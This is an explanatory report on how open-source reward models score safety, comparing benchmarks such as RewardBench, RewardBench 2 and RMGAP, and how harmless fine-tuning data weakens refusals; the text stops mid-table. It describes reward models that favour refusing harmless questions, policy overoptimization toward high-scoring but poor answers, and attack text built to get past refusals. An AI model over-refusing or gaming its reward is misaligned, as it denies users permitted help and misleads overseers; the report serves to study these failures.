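# How reliably open-source reward models judge safety, and whether they agree across datasets

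## How a reward model scores an answer and what "safe" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Training a chatbot requires far more judgments than people can make by comparing answers by hand, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments, train a reward model to reproduce them, and then use its scores in place of further human judgments.

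An open-source reward model is one whose weights anyone can download, though its training data may not be public. A team that wants to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on a smaller dataset) can use one instead of collecting human judgments. Whether that is wise for safety depends on what the training procedure determines about the score and on what the people who labelled the training data took "safe" to mean.

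### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models are built from language models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots. Meta took a trained chat model and replaced the layer that predicts the next piece of text with one that outputs a single number. The input is the answer, its prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation.

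The training data are preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected these pairs in bulk for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, by asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

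Training then adjusts the network so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the gap is 2, exp(-2) is about 0.135, and the probability that the labeller prefers A is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human label. The loss here is about 0.13 if the labeller chose A and about 2.13 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training pushes A's score down and B's score up strongly. The push is proportional to one minus the probability of the human label, so a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin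 hardly changes the weights.

The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gets about 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the gap between them is 0.01 or 10.

A reward model should not be expected to match human labels 100% of the time, because people disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a safety dataset from Peking University, reports 61% agreement on which of two answers is more harmless. Accuracy also depends heavily on how different the two answers are. Meta's safety reward model correctly ranked 94.3% of the safety test pairs in which annotators had marked one answer "significantly better", and 55.3%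 of those in which they had marked it negligibly better or were unsure. Its average over all the pairs was 64.5%, which depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs in the test set as much as on the reward model.

### What the training loss leaves open

Adding the same constant c to both scores in a pair changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the gap (r_A + c) - (r_B + c) is still r_A - r_B. Scores of 103 and 101 fit the label just as well as scores of 3 and 1. The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves this and adds that no such shift can change ranking accuracy or the choice of the best answer to a given prompt.

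The loss therefore constrains only the score differences between answers to the same prompt and does not guarantee that scores are comparable between prompts. For example, a reward model might give two cover letters written for one prompt scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to a question about storing cooked rice scores of 0.5 and -1.5. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers would keep both cover letters. Adding 4 to both rice scores would make the two highest scores 4.5 and 3, so the developer would keep the better answer to each prompt. The training loss is the same for both sets of scores, so the preference data cannot be used to determine which set is right.

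Ouyang and colleagues partly corrected for the invariance by shifting their reward model's output before using it, so that answers written by their labellers had an average score of zero. This sets one zero point for the whole dataset but does not change any differences between prompts.

In practice, reward model scores can help compare answers to different prompts, even though the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran six open reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and kept the top-scoring 30% of answers across 378 prompts. The selected answers had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average that the same reward model gave to a separate batch of answers to that prompt. This doesn't change how answers to the same prompt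 rank, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The average score for each prompt had evidently carried useful information. The two largest drops came from reward models trained only on pairs of answers.

It is less clear how far that information can be trusted. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the human ratings show practically no difference in quality from one prompt to another, but differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. All of these figures concern helpfulness, and safety scores could be more or less reliable.

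Other training methods do fix the level of the scores. One is regression, which *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) describes as the alternative to Bradley-Terry training when each answer has its own rating. The loss is the squared difference between score and rating, so it increases when scores shift away from the ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect by training matched networks on the same ratings, with and without the part of the loss that ties a prompt's average score to its average rating. In the larger networks, the version with that part selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without it. A developer choosing by ranking accuracy would still have picked the worse filter, because the version without that part ranked answers more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%).

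A more direct remedy for safety is the cost model trained by Ji and colleagues, in which a higher score means more harm. They added a second term to the pairwise loss that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Shifting the scores by a constant now raises the loss, because it moves answers across zero. On test data the model put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.4% of pairs correctly, so telling safe from unsafe was evidently easier than ordering answers by how harmful they were. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for another option, which is to ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. The theory allows this, and the constants no longer cancel because they belong to different prompts.

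Scores from different reward models are even less comparable. Each model has its own zero and its own unit, so a score of 5 from one has no equivalent on another. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), changing the layout of a set of programming answers lowered some of the scores from every reward model tested. The average drop was 0.86 points on one model and 20.31 on another.

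### Four uses of the scores

Filtering depends more than any other use on comparing scores across prompts, because a developer scores every example in a training set and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The other uses involve comparing answers to the same prompt, which is what the Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model to do.

In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers selected this way. A reward model can also label pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The answer with the higher score is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". If the reward model scores the worse answer higher, the labels are swapped and the language model learns to move away from the better answer.

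Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a reward model. The language model being trained, known as the policy model, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds, the policy model can drift towards answers that score well without being good, a failure known as overoptimization. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy model moved away from its starting point. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters as well as the order of the scores, because training balances the score against the penalty.

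### Three things that "judging safety" can mean

*Harmlessness* concerns the content of an answer. In BeaverTails, an answer counts as harmless only if, judged together with its question, it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. Helpfulness is a separate property. Ji and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making methamphetamine, which are helpful to the person asking but extremely harmful.

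*Correct refusal* means that the answer declines when the request calls for it and complies when it does not. If a user asks how to kill a frozen program and the assistant politely says it cannot help with killing, the answer is harmless, but the assistant should have helped. A high score would be correct as a judgment of harmlessness but not of refusal. An answer can also refuse correctly and still be harmful, as when an assistant declines to write a false and damaging post about a colleague but then repeatedly insults the user. In that case, a high score would be correct only as a judgment of refusal.

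*Training effect* is how an answer changes a policy model trained on it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3 on MedicalInstruct, a set of ordinary, harmless medical questions and answers. The model's unsafe-response rate, the percentage of harmful test questions for which its answer is judged unsafe, rose from 4.4% to 15.3%. High scores for those medical answers would be correct as measures of harmlessness, and of compliance, since medical questions should be answered, but wrong as predictions of how training on the answers affects a model's safety.

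The problem lies in the dataset as a whole and in the model trained on it, so an annotator reading one of those answers could not see it, and preference labels do not record it. A developer who filters data by score to get a safer model is assuming that the answers people prefer also make safer training data. That assumption has to be tested separately.

Preference labels contain some information about harmlessness and correct refusal, but less than the word "safety" on a dataset suggests. Touvron and colleagues recorded whether each answer in their safety pairs was safe. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one was not. In the other 82%, a correct ranking does not separate a safe answer from an unsafe one, because both answers were safe (47%) or both were unsafe (35%). When both are unsafe, the correct ranking puts an unsafe answer on top. The loss depends only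 on the difference between the two scores, so training on such pairs does not push a reward model to give the less bad of two unsafe answers a low absolute score.

The labelling instructions matter as much. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labellers had to guess how someone would use it. A reward model trained on labels that put helpfulness first can predict those labels accurately and still score compliance with a harmful request above a refusal.

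Safety rules vary between deployments. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, point out that an answer suitable for a creative-writing assistant may break compliance rules in financial services. An ordinary reward model has one notion of harm built into its weights, and changing it requires new labels and retraining. Their model takes a written safety policy as input, so it can score the same answer differently under a strict policy and a lenient one. Most open-source reward models in common use don't take a policy as input.

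### The preference datasets and their labellers

HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models and choose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness half, the workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so training treats the answer they did not pick as the preferred one. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Reward models trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other, because an answer that fully complies with a dangerous request can be both helpful and harmful. Training on a mixture of both halves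 largely fixed this.

BeaverTails takes its questions from earlier attempts to provoke language models and its answers from a small open model, Alpaca-7B. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one, which makes the order of those pairs more dependable than in HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same Peking University group, also separates helpfulness preferences from safety preferences.

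UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 serve a more general purpose. In UltraFeedback, the language model GPT-4 rated answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, human raters scored answers for helpfulness and related qualities such as correctness, and each published score is an average over three raters. Neither dataset has a rating for harm, so a reward model trained on them alone learns about safety only where raters marked a harmful answer down for some other reason.

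## How safety accuracy changes from one test dataset to another

A safety score depends on the test as much as on the reward model. Some reward models score close to 90% on one safety test and close to chance on another. The commonly used tests differ in where their prompts and answers came from, who decided which answer was right, and what score guessing would get, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing these details.

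### RewardBench

Until 2024, most open-source reward models came without a public test set, and developers checked them against leftover pairs from older datasets. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench as a common test and ran more than 80 models on it. Newer models have since outperformed nearly all of them, but the detailed safety results still clearly show how reward models go wrong.

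RewardBench consists of preference pairs, so chance is 50%. The Safety section has 740 items from three sources.

In the first 200 pairs, half the prompts are designed to draw out dangerous answers and half to draw out offensive ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the prompts, starting from examples written by people. The chosen answers are refusals from GPT-3.5. The rejected answers come from Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of the small open model Mistral 7B, and the researchers checked by hand that each one was harmful.

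Another 136 items come from Do-Not-Answer, a dataset of questions that a responsible model should decline. In each item, the chosen answer is harmless and the rejected answer was labeled harmful in Do-Not-Answer.

The remaining 404 come from XSTest, a dataset built to detect exaggerated caution. The model should refuse in 154 of them. The other 250 are harmless questions containing alarming words, such as a novelist's request for help describing an assassination. For these, the chosen answer complies and the rejected answer refuses. When none of the language models had refused one of these questions, Lambert and colleagues used a stock one-sentence refusal as the rejected answer.

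The type of prompt, rather than a vote on which answer people preferred, determines whether refusing is correct, and the researchers checked that the two answers fitted this rule. This avoids much of the disagreement found in crowdworkers' labels. It also makes the two answers very different, so a reward model can rank many pairs correctly just by recognising a refusal.

The 250 harmless questions only partly guard against this. If the chosen answers from Do-Not-Answer all count as refusals, a rule that always scored the refusal higher would rank 490 of the 740 pairs (66%) correctly, while one that always scored compliance higher would get 34%. A Safety score in the sixties is therefore well above random guessing but no better than always favoring refusal, whatever the question.

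### Opposite faults behind one average

The two halves of XSTest measure these faults separately. The table shows results, in percent, for eight of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested. The last column shows the Safety average recalculated from the subset scores and the number of items in each subset.

| Model | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Published Safety average | Recalculated average |
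|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100.0 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| PKU cost model | 99.4 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 73.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 93.5 | 94.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| UltraRM-13B | 64.9 | 94.4 | 56.0 | 59.9 |
| PairRM | 36.4 | 95.2 | 40.1 | 47.7 |
| PKU reward model | 15.6 | 78.8 | 29.4 | 37.6 |

The PKU cost model, from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails, scores harm, so a lower score means a better answer. It ranked 153 of the 154 should-refuse pairs correctly, but on the harmless questions it ranked the refusal above the useful answer in 162 of 250 cases. A developer who used it alone to choose between answers would get an assistant that refuses many ordinary users' harmless questions.

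The same group's reward model trained on helpfulness preferences has the reverse problem. It ranked only 24 of the 154 should-refuse pairs correctly, and 3 of the 100 pairs with dangerous prompts. Both results reflect the kind of label each model learned from, and the group designed the two models for use together.

UltraRM-13B, a general-purpose reward model, behaved the same way. It did well on the harmless questions but scored the refusal higher on only 30 of the 100 dangerous prompts and 28 of the 100 offensive ones. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. A second table in their paper gives slightly different figures for this model, with the same pattern. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers directly, was the most extreme case, ranking the refusal first for only one of the 100 offensive prompts.

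UltraRM's errors all lean in one direction, even though its 56% average is close to what guessing would produce. It would be fairly reliable for choosing answers to harmless questions and worse than chance for dangerous ones.

Two models can also reach the same average by opposite routes. Some of the entries in RewardBench are chat models trained with DPO, which have an implied reward score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

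Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the model it started from, and β is a constant set in training. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. An answer scores high if DPO training made it more likely. On this measure, the small chat model Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the larger Matter-0.1-7B-boost have nearly the same published Safety averages, 66.1% and 66.3%. But Qwen judged 87.0% of the should-refuse pairs and 16.8% of the should-respond pairs correctly, while Matter judged 57.8% and 96.8% correctly.

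The published averages also favour refusal, apparently because two weights were swapped. Lambert and colleagues state that each subset is weighted by its number of prompts, which would give the should-respond half of XSTest a weight of 250 and the should-refuse half a weight of 154. The averages in their full Safety table instead match a weight of 154 for the should-respond half and 250 for the should-refuse half. The difference is small for most of the stronger models but 8.3 points for the cost model. Its published average is just above that of Eurus-RM-7B, a more balanced model, but would be almost eight points below it with the stated weights. The swap also raises the score of a rule that always refuses from 66% to 79%, so a published average of 81.8% is only about three points better than always refusing.

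Even among questions that call for caution, accuracy depends on how the researchers assembled the pairs. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, one of the stronger models, ranked 97.4% of XSTest's should-refuse pairs correctly but only 61.8% of the Do-Not-Answer pairs. Starling-RM-34B had the same two scores. One likely reason is that the chosen answers in Do-Not-Answer need only be harmless, so they may look less like standard refusals. A reward model that has mostly learned to recognise refusals would rank those pairs less accurately.

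Small changes in training data can alter how cautious a model is. Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta are two DPO-trained chat models that differ, according to Lambert and colleagues, only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback dataset. The beta version scored 17.5 points lower on the should-refuse pairs (61.7% against 79.2%) and only 0.8 points higher on the should-respond pairs, which contain harmless questions that the alpha version already handled well. The researchers link the gap in safety to the removal of refusals from UltraFeedback.

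### Four answers instead of two

Later tests moved closer to best-of-N selection, where a reward model has to find one good answer among several. RMB, a benchmark from 2024, covers 49 real-world scenarios and tests reward models on both pairs and longer lists of answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that RMB's prompts were written by people but were not new. It also classes RMB as a test of agreement, in which the right answer is the one preferred by a human or a language model acting as judge. A high score therefore means that the reward model agrees with that judge, and any bias in the judge becomes part of the standard. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on pairs, and one time in N when one answer has to beat all the others in a list of N.

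RewardBench 2 goes back to answers that are right or wrong by a stated rule. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model scores four answers and is marked right only if it gives the one correct answer the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth domain covers questions with several correct answers.

The Safety domain has 450 items, with prompts from CoCoNot, an earlier dataset about when language models should and should not comply. Malik and colleagues collected answers from a pool of language models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer complied, with separate grading rules for each type of request. They then checked every item by hand. They tried to keep the test conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

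They describe each Safety item as one answer that does not comply and three that do, which would mean the correct answer is always the noncompliant one. The benchmark has no counterpart to RewardBench's 250 harmless questions, so a reward model with the same fault as the PKU cost model could score very highly. Its Safety score is best read as measuring how reliably a reward model recognises noncompliance when that is the correct response.

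Open models do well on it. These are the leading open reward models in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, chosen by Safety score:

| Reward model | Safety | Average over six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9 | 75.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 96.4 | 76.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8 | 76.7 |

The order of these four means little. With 450 items, a score around 96% has a margin of error of nearly two points in either direction, and the scores in the table span only 1.1 points. Safety was also one of the easier domains. The same four models scored between 37.2% and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as a ban on a particular letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, two large commercial language models prompted to act as judges, scored 88.1% and 89.5% on Safety, below all four.

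Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of any such drop comes from the format. Suppose a reward model has a 90% chance of ranking the right answer above any one wrong answer. If its three comparisons were independent, its chance of winning all three would be

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. The reward model would be exactly as good as before, but its score would be 17 points lower.

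The three comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the right answer's score. If that score is unusually low, the right answer probably loses to several competitors at once. With random scoring, the right answer has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. If the comparisons were independent, it would win all three 12.5% of the time. It actually wins all three 25% of the time, because each of the four answers is equally likely to score highest.

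Without the results for individual items, pairwise accuracy gives only a range for the four-answer score. Suppose a reward model makes three comparisons for each of 100 questions and gets 30 of the 300 wrong. It scores 70% if the errors fall on 30 different questions, and 90% if they fall on ten questions with three errors each. The formula's 73% is near the bottom of this range.

A score of 94% with four answers to choose from is therefore a stronger result than 94% with two if the pairs are equally hard, but they rarely are. The wrong answers in RewardBench's dangerous and offensive subsets came from one uncensored model, while those in RewardBench 2 came from a wider pool, so no formula can convert one score into the other.

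### Safety questions with no refusals

People want different things from an answer to the same question. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measures whether reward models adjust when a prompt makes those preferences clear. The benchmark has 1,097 instances in four domains (chat, writing, reasoning and safety), and Zhou and Li ran 24 reward models on it.

Each instance starts from a prompt in an existing dataset. Seven language models wrote the answers, four per prompt, each following a different style profile. A profile sets a level from one to five for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two profiles for the same prompt must differ by at least eight levels in total, for example by two levels on four of the dimensions. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, intended to make that answer the only suitable one. Each new prompt also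 has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per instance and 13,164 overall.

One Safety instance in the benchmark concerns the definition of "armed robbery". When the request is for a precise legal definition, the reward model should score a terse, highly formal answer highest. When the request is to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop, it should score a casual, wordy answer highest.

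The original prompts in the Safety domain come from the harmless part of XSTest and from FalseReject, another collection of harmless questions that sound alarming. Zhou and Li left out harmful prompts because the refusals they produce vary too little in style. They then removed answers containing standard refusal phrases. The remaining data tests whether the reward model picks the style of safe answer that fits the user's stated need. A model could do very well on this test and still score bomb-making instructions above a refusal, because the test includes no such comparison.

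Two language models also reviewed the prompts and answers to decide which answer was right, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers checked a random 20% of the data by hand. If a prompt suits more than one of the answers, a sensible ranking could count as an error, so flaws in the test may explain some of the gap between the scores and 100%.

The scores are low, with a best pairwise accuracy of 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, against a chance level of 50%. On Safety alone, that model got 73.24%. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, an ordinary reward model, got 63.93% of the Safety pairs, compared with 55.01% for a DPO-trained chat model from the same family. The weakest figures came from asking the general language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rate each answer separately, which gave 51.01% on Safety and 43.77% overall. The overall figure is probably below chance because the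 scoring rule requires the right answer to score strictly higher, so a language model that gives many answers the same rating fails every tied pair.

When the right answer had to beat all three alternatives, the best average over the four domains was 49.27%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 49.16% and scored 53.38% on Safety. The independence formula cubes the model's 69.97% accuracy on single comparisons, which gives 34%, about 15 points below its average. Its errors evidently clustered on the harder instances, as one would expect if a right answer with a low score loses several comparisons at once.

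The same model scored 94.0% on the Safety domain of RewardBench 2. The gap of more than 40 points comes from the tasks rather than the format, since both tests have four answers and a chance level of 25%. In RewardBench 2, the right answer differs from the other three in whether it complies, which is usually obvious from the text. In RMGAP, all four answers are meant to be safe, and the reward model has to pick up on details in the prompt to identify which style the user asked for.

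RewardBench and RMGAP both use questions from XSTest, but they test different skills. RewardBench uses the harmless questions to check whether a reward model scores compliance above refusal, and several of the models tested ranked more than 90% of those pairs correctly. RMGAP rewrites questions from XSTest and compares different styles of compliance. A developer who sees "Safety" and "XSTest" in the descriptions of both benchmarks could easily assume that they measure the same skill.

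### Training on one dataset and testing on another

All of the differences so far could come from how researchers built the tests. Another approach is to compare a reward model's accuracy on the kind of data it learned from with its accuracy on other data. In an early example, Touvron and colleagues trained a safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model for Llama 2, then ran each on both of Meta's test sets. The safety model ranked 64.5% of the safety pairs and 56.2% of the helpfulness pairs correctly. The helpfulness model ranked 63.2% of the helpfulness pairs and 62.8% of the safety pairs correctly.

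The helpfulness model was nearly as good at safety as the safety model, but the safety model was poor at helpfulness. The helpfulness model's training data included a large share of Meta's safety pairs and other public data, so its result doesn't mean that helpfulness labels teach safety. Helpfulness data made up only about a tenth of the safety model's mixture. The difference between the two models fits those proportions and is in line with Bai and colleagues' results for mixed training data.

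Accuracy can vary more between datasets when a model's training data is narrower. Lambert and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench and on the test sets of several older preference datasets. One model, hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, is named after Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It scored 75.7% on the helpfulness half of that dataset, the highest of any model they list, but only 41.8% on the harmlessness half and 35.1% on RewardBench Safety. We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned only the helpfulness labels. On pairs with dangerous prompts, it scored the refusal higher in 6 out of 100.

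SteamSHP-XL, which researchers at Stanford built around SHP, is a similar case. SHP uses votes on Reddit to infer which answers people preferred. The model ranked 79.6% of the SHP test pairs correctly, but only 38.4% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and 29.0% of the pairs in RewardBench Safety. Popular answers on Reddit are usually attempts to answer the question, so training on SHP does little to teach a model to score refusals highly.

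These two models are small and old, so their failures are not surprising. The results for stronger models are more troubling because they involve two tests that are both meant to measure harmlessness.

| Model | RewardBench Safety (published average) | Anthropic harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2 | 58.8 |
| RLHFlow pair-preference model (8B) | 89.7 | 52.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 88.2 | 59.9 |
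| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 87.8 | 48.4 |
| PKU cost model | 81.8 | 67.8 |

FsfairX judges nearly 90% of pairs correctly on one test but scores slightly below chance on the other. The ranking also changes: the PKU cost model has the lowest score of the five in the first column and the highest in the second. Only two of all the models that Lambert and colleagues list scored higher than it on that second test.

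One possible explanation is that the Anthropic labels are unreliable. The crowdworkers had little guidance, and Lambert and colleagues say accuracy on such test sets tops out at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. In their results, the best score any model got on the harmlessness pairs was 72.3%. They left those pairs out of the leaderboard because they judged that their own Safety section better represented what the models can do.

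The other explanation is that the strong general models may have learned to tell a refusal from a harmful answer but little about degrees of harm. Noisy labels cannot fully explain the results, since the PKU cost model scored 19 points above FsfairX on the same labels. The cost model's training included comparisons of how harmful two answers were, which is close to what the Anthropic workers judged.

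A high RewardBench score offers some reassurance to developers who need a reward model to separate refusals from dangerous instructions. Developers who need to rank several imperfect answers to a sensitive question, none of them a refusal, have much less evidence to go on, and the second column of the table is probably the most relevant to them.

### Overlap between training data and test prompts

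A high score can also come from contamination, which occurs when a reward model's training pairs include prompts from the benchmark or close copies of them. The model may then rank the test answers correctly because it has already learned which kind of answer is preferred for those prompts. In that case, its accuracy on new prompts would be lower than the benchmark suggests.

Skywork-Reward is one of the most widely used families of open reward models. Its first release, in 2024, used preference data in which some prompts overlapped with those in RewardBench. The developers later removed the overlapping pairs and published retrained models labelled v0.2. Leaderboards often list both versions, and the names are easy to confuse.

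Malik and colleagues tested both versions of the 27-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2, which uses different questions from RewardBench. The average fell from 75.8% in the first release to 75.3% in the cleaned one, while safety accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.9%, a difference of about 12 items out of 450. Removing the overlapping pairs therefore caused no clear loss of accuracy. The first version also scored well on these different questions, so it was not a weak reward model that had merely memorised a test. The comparison doesn't establish how much the overlap had inflated the first version's score on RewardBench. That would require comparing its accuracy on the overlapping prompts with its accuracy on equally difficult prompts it had not seen.

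More often, models have a milder familiarity with the test data. Lambert and colleagues point out that UltraRM and PairRM had trained on the training portions of several older datasets and were then evaluated on the test portions. The test pairs were new to the models, but the annotators, instructions and style of the answers were the same. Scores from such a test measure how well a model has learned the patterns of one dataset, and the results for SteamSHP show that little of this may carry over to safety.

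RewardBench 2 was partly a response to contamination. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations of language models to rule out overlap. The Safety domain benefits least from these precautions. Its prompts come from CoCoNot, which was already public, so developers could have trained on them. Anyone relying on a Safety score above 95% should therefore check the reward model's training data for CoCoNot prompts, which is possible only when the developer has published that data.

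## Choosing safer training data within one dataset

Developers fine-tune chat models to improve them at one job, such as answering medical questions or writing Python. Even harmless training data can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues, reports this effect both for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

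Filtering training data by reward score would be an easy remedy if the highest-scoring examples did the least damage. Li and colleagues tested this with five open-source reward models. For all five, training on the high-scoring examples produced a safer model than training on the low-scoring ones. However, they used only one dataset and one policy model, and they did not compare the result with a random selection.

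### How harmless data weakens refusals

Li and colleagues first measured the damage from training on unfiltered data. They used four datasets: MedicalInstruct (26,357 medical questions and answers), CRAFTSG (26,346 questions about Singapore, answered by GPT-4), PythonCodeInstruct (18,612 programming tasks) and OpenPlatypus (24,926 problems in science, code and mathematics). They held back 1,000 items from each and kept the model version that best predicted those items.

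The three policy models were the chat versions of Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion). Li and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They made three passes through each dataset.

The safety test used 10,000 harmful questions from SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark. Half were plain requests, such as how to make a bomb. The other half added text designed to get past a model's refusals. A separate judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The policy models ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed chatbot normally has, so the rates may differ from those of a finished product.

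The table gives the unsafe-response rates in percent, with plain questions first and attack-enhanced questions second.

| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 / 36.7 | 16.0 / 93.8 | 4.1 / 86.5 |
| CRAFTSG | 4.1 / 29.0 | 21.7 / 92.8 | 4.4 / 79.3 |
| MedicalInstruct | 15.3 / 95.8 | 41.2 / 98.0 | 11.1 / 88.1 |
| PythonCodeInstruct | 4.3 / 73.4 | 29.8 / 99.2 | 3.2 / 90.8 |
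| OpenPlatypus | 3.7 / 57.3 | 46.7 / 98.2 | 5.6 / 87.8 |

The damage depends on both the dataset and the model. OpenPlatypus nearly tripled Mistral's rate on plain questions but slightly lowered Llama-3's. The programming data doubled Llama-3's rate under attack, which Li and colleagues would have missed if they had asked only plain questions. CRAFTSG did little harm to any of the three models and made Llama-3 and Qwen2 more resistant to attacks.

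A toxicity filter cannot solve this problem, because the examples contain nothing toxic. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for the loss of safety. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the model's weights, so a little further training can undo it. The model may also drift back towards its behaviour from pre-training, which involved far more data.

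Li and colleagues looked for causes in the datasets' text. Every instruction in MedicalInstruct tells the model it is a medical professional. Removing that role lowered Llama-3's rate under attack from 95.8% to 77.3%, but Qwen2's rate on plain questions rose from 11.1% to 13.4%.

A second feature, statements with phrases such as "as a language model", had a much larger effect. They appear in about 15% of CRAFTSG's answers, usually because GPT-4 was explaining that it had no recent information. Li and colleagues deleted these statements from a version of the dataset rewritten in plain paragraphs. Llama-3's rate then rose from 3.1% to 39.3% on plain questions and from 33.5% to 90.4% under attack. They conclude that such statements remind the model of its identity. A simpler possibility is that training on them preserved the model's tendency to refuse, since they usually came with an apology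 or a partial refusal.

Filtering can only work well if the damage comes from particular examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to a small subset of the data, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It compares models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, either picked at random or chosen because their training updates conflicted least with the model's safety training. The chosen examples consistently did less damage than the random ones, but the resulting models still gave unsafe answers to more than 52% of harmful questions.

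### High and low scores in a medical dataset

Li and colleagues chose reward models that ranked well on RewardBench. The scores below are the models' overall RewardBench averages from January 2025, not their scores on its Safety section.

| Reward model | Starting point | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma (27B) | Gemma-2-27B-it | 94.3 |
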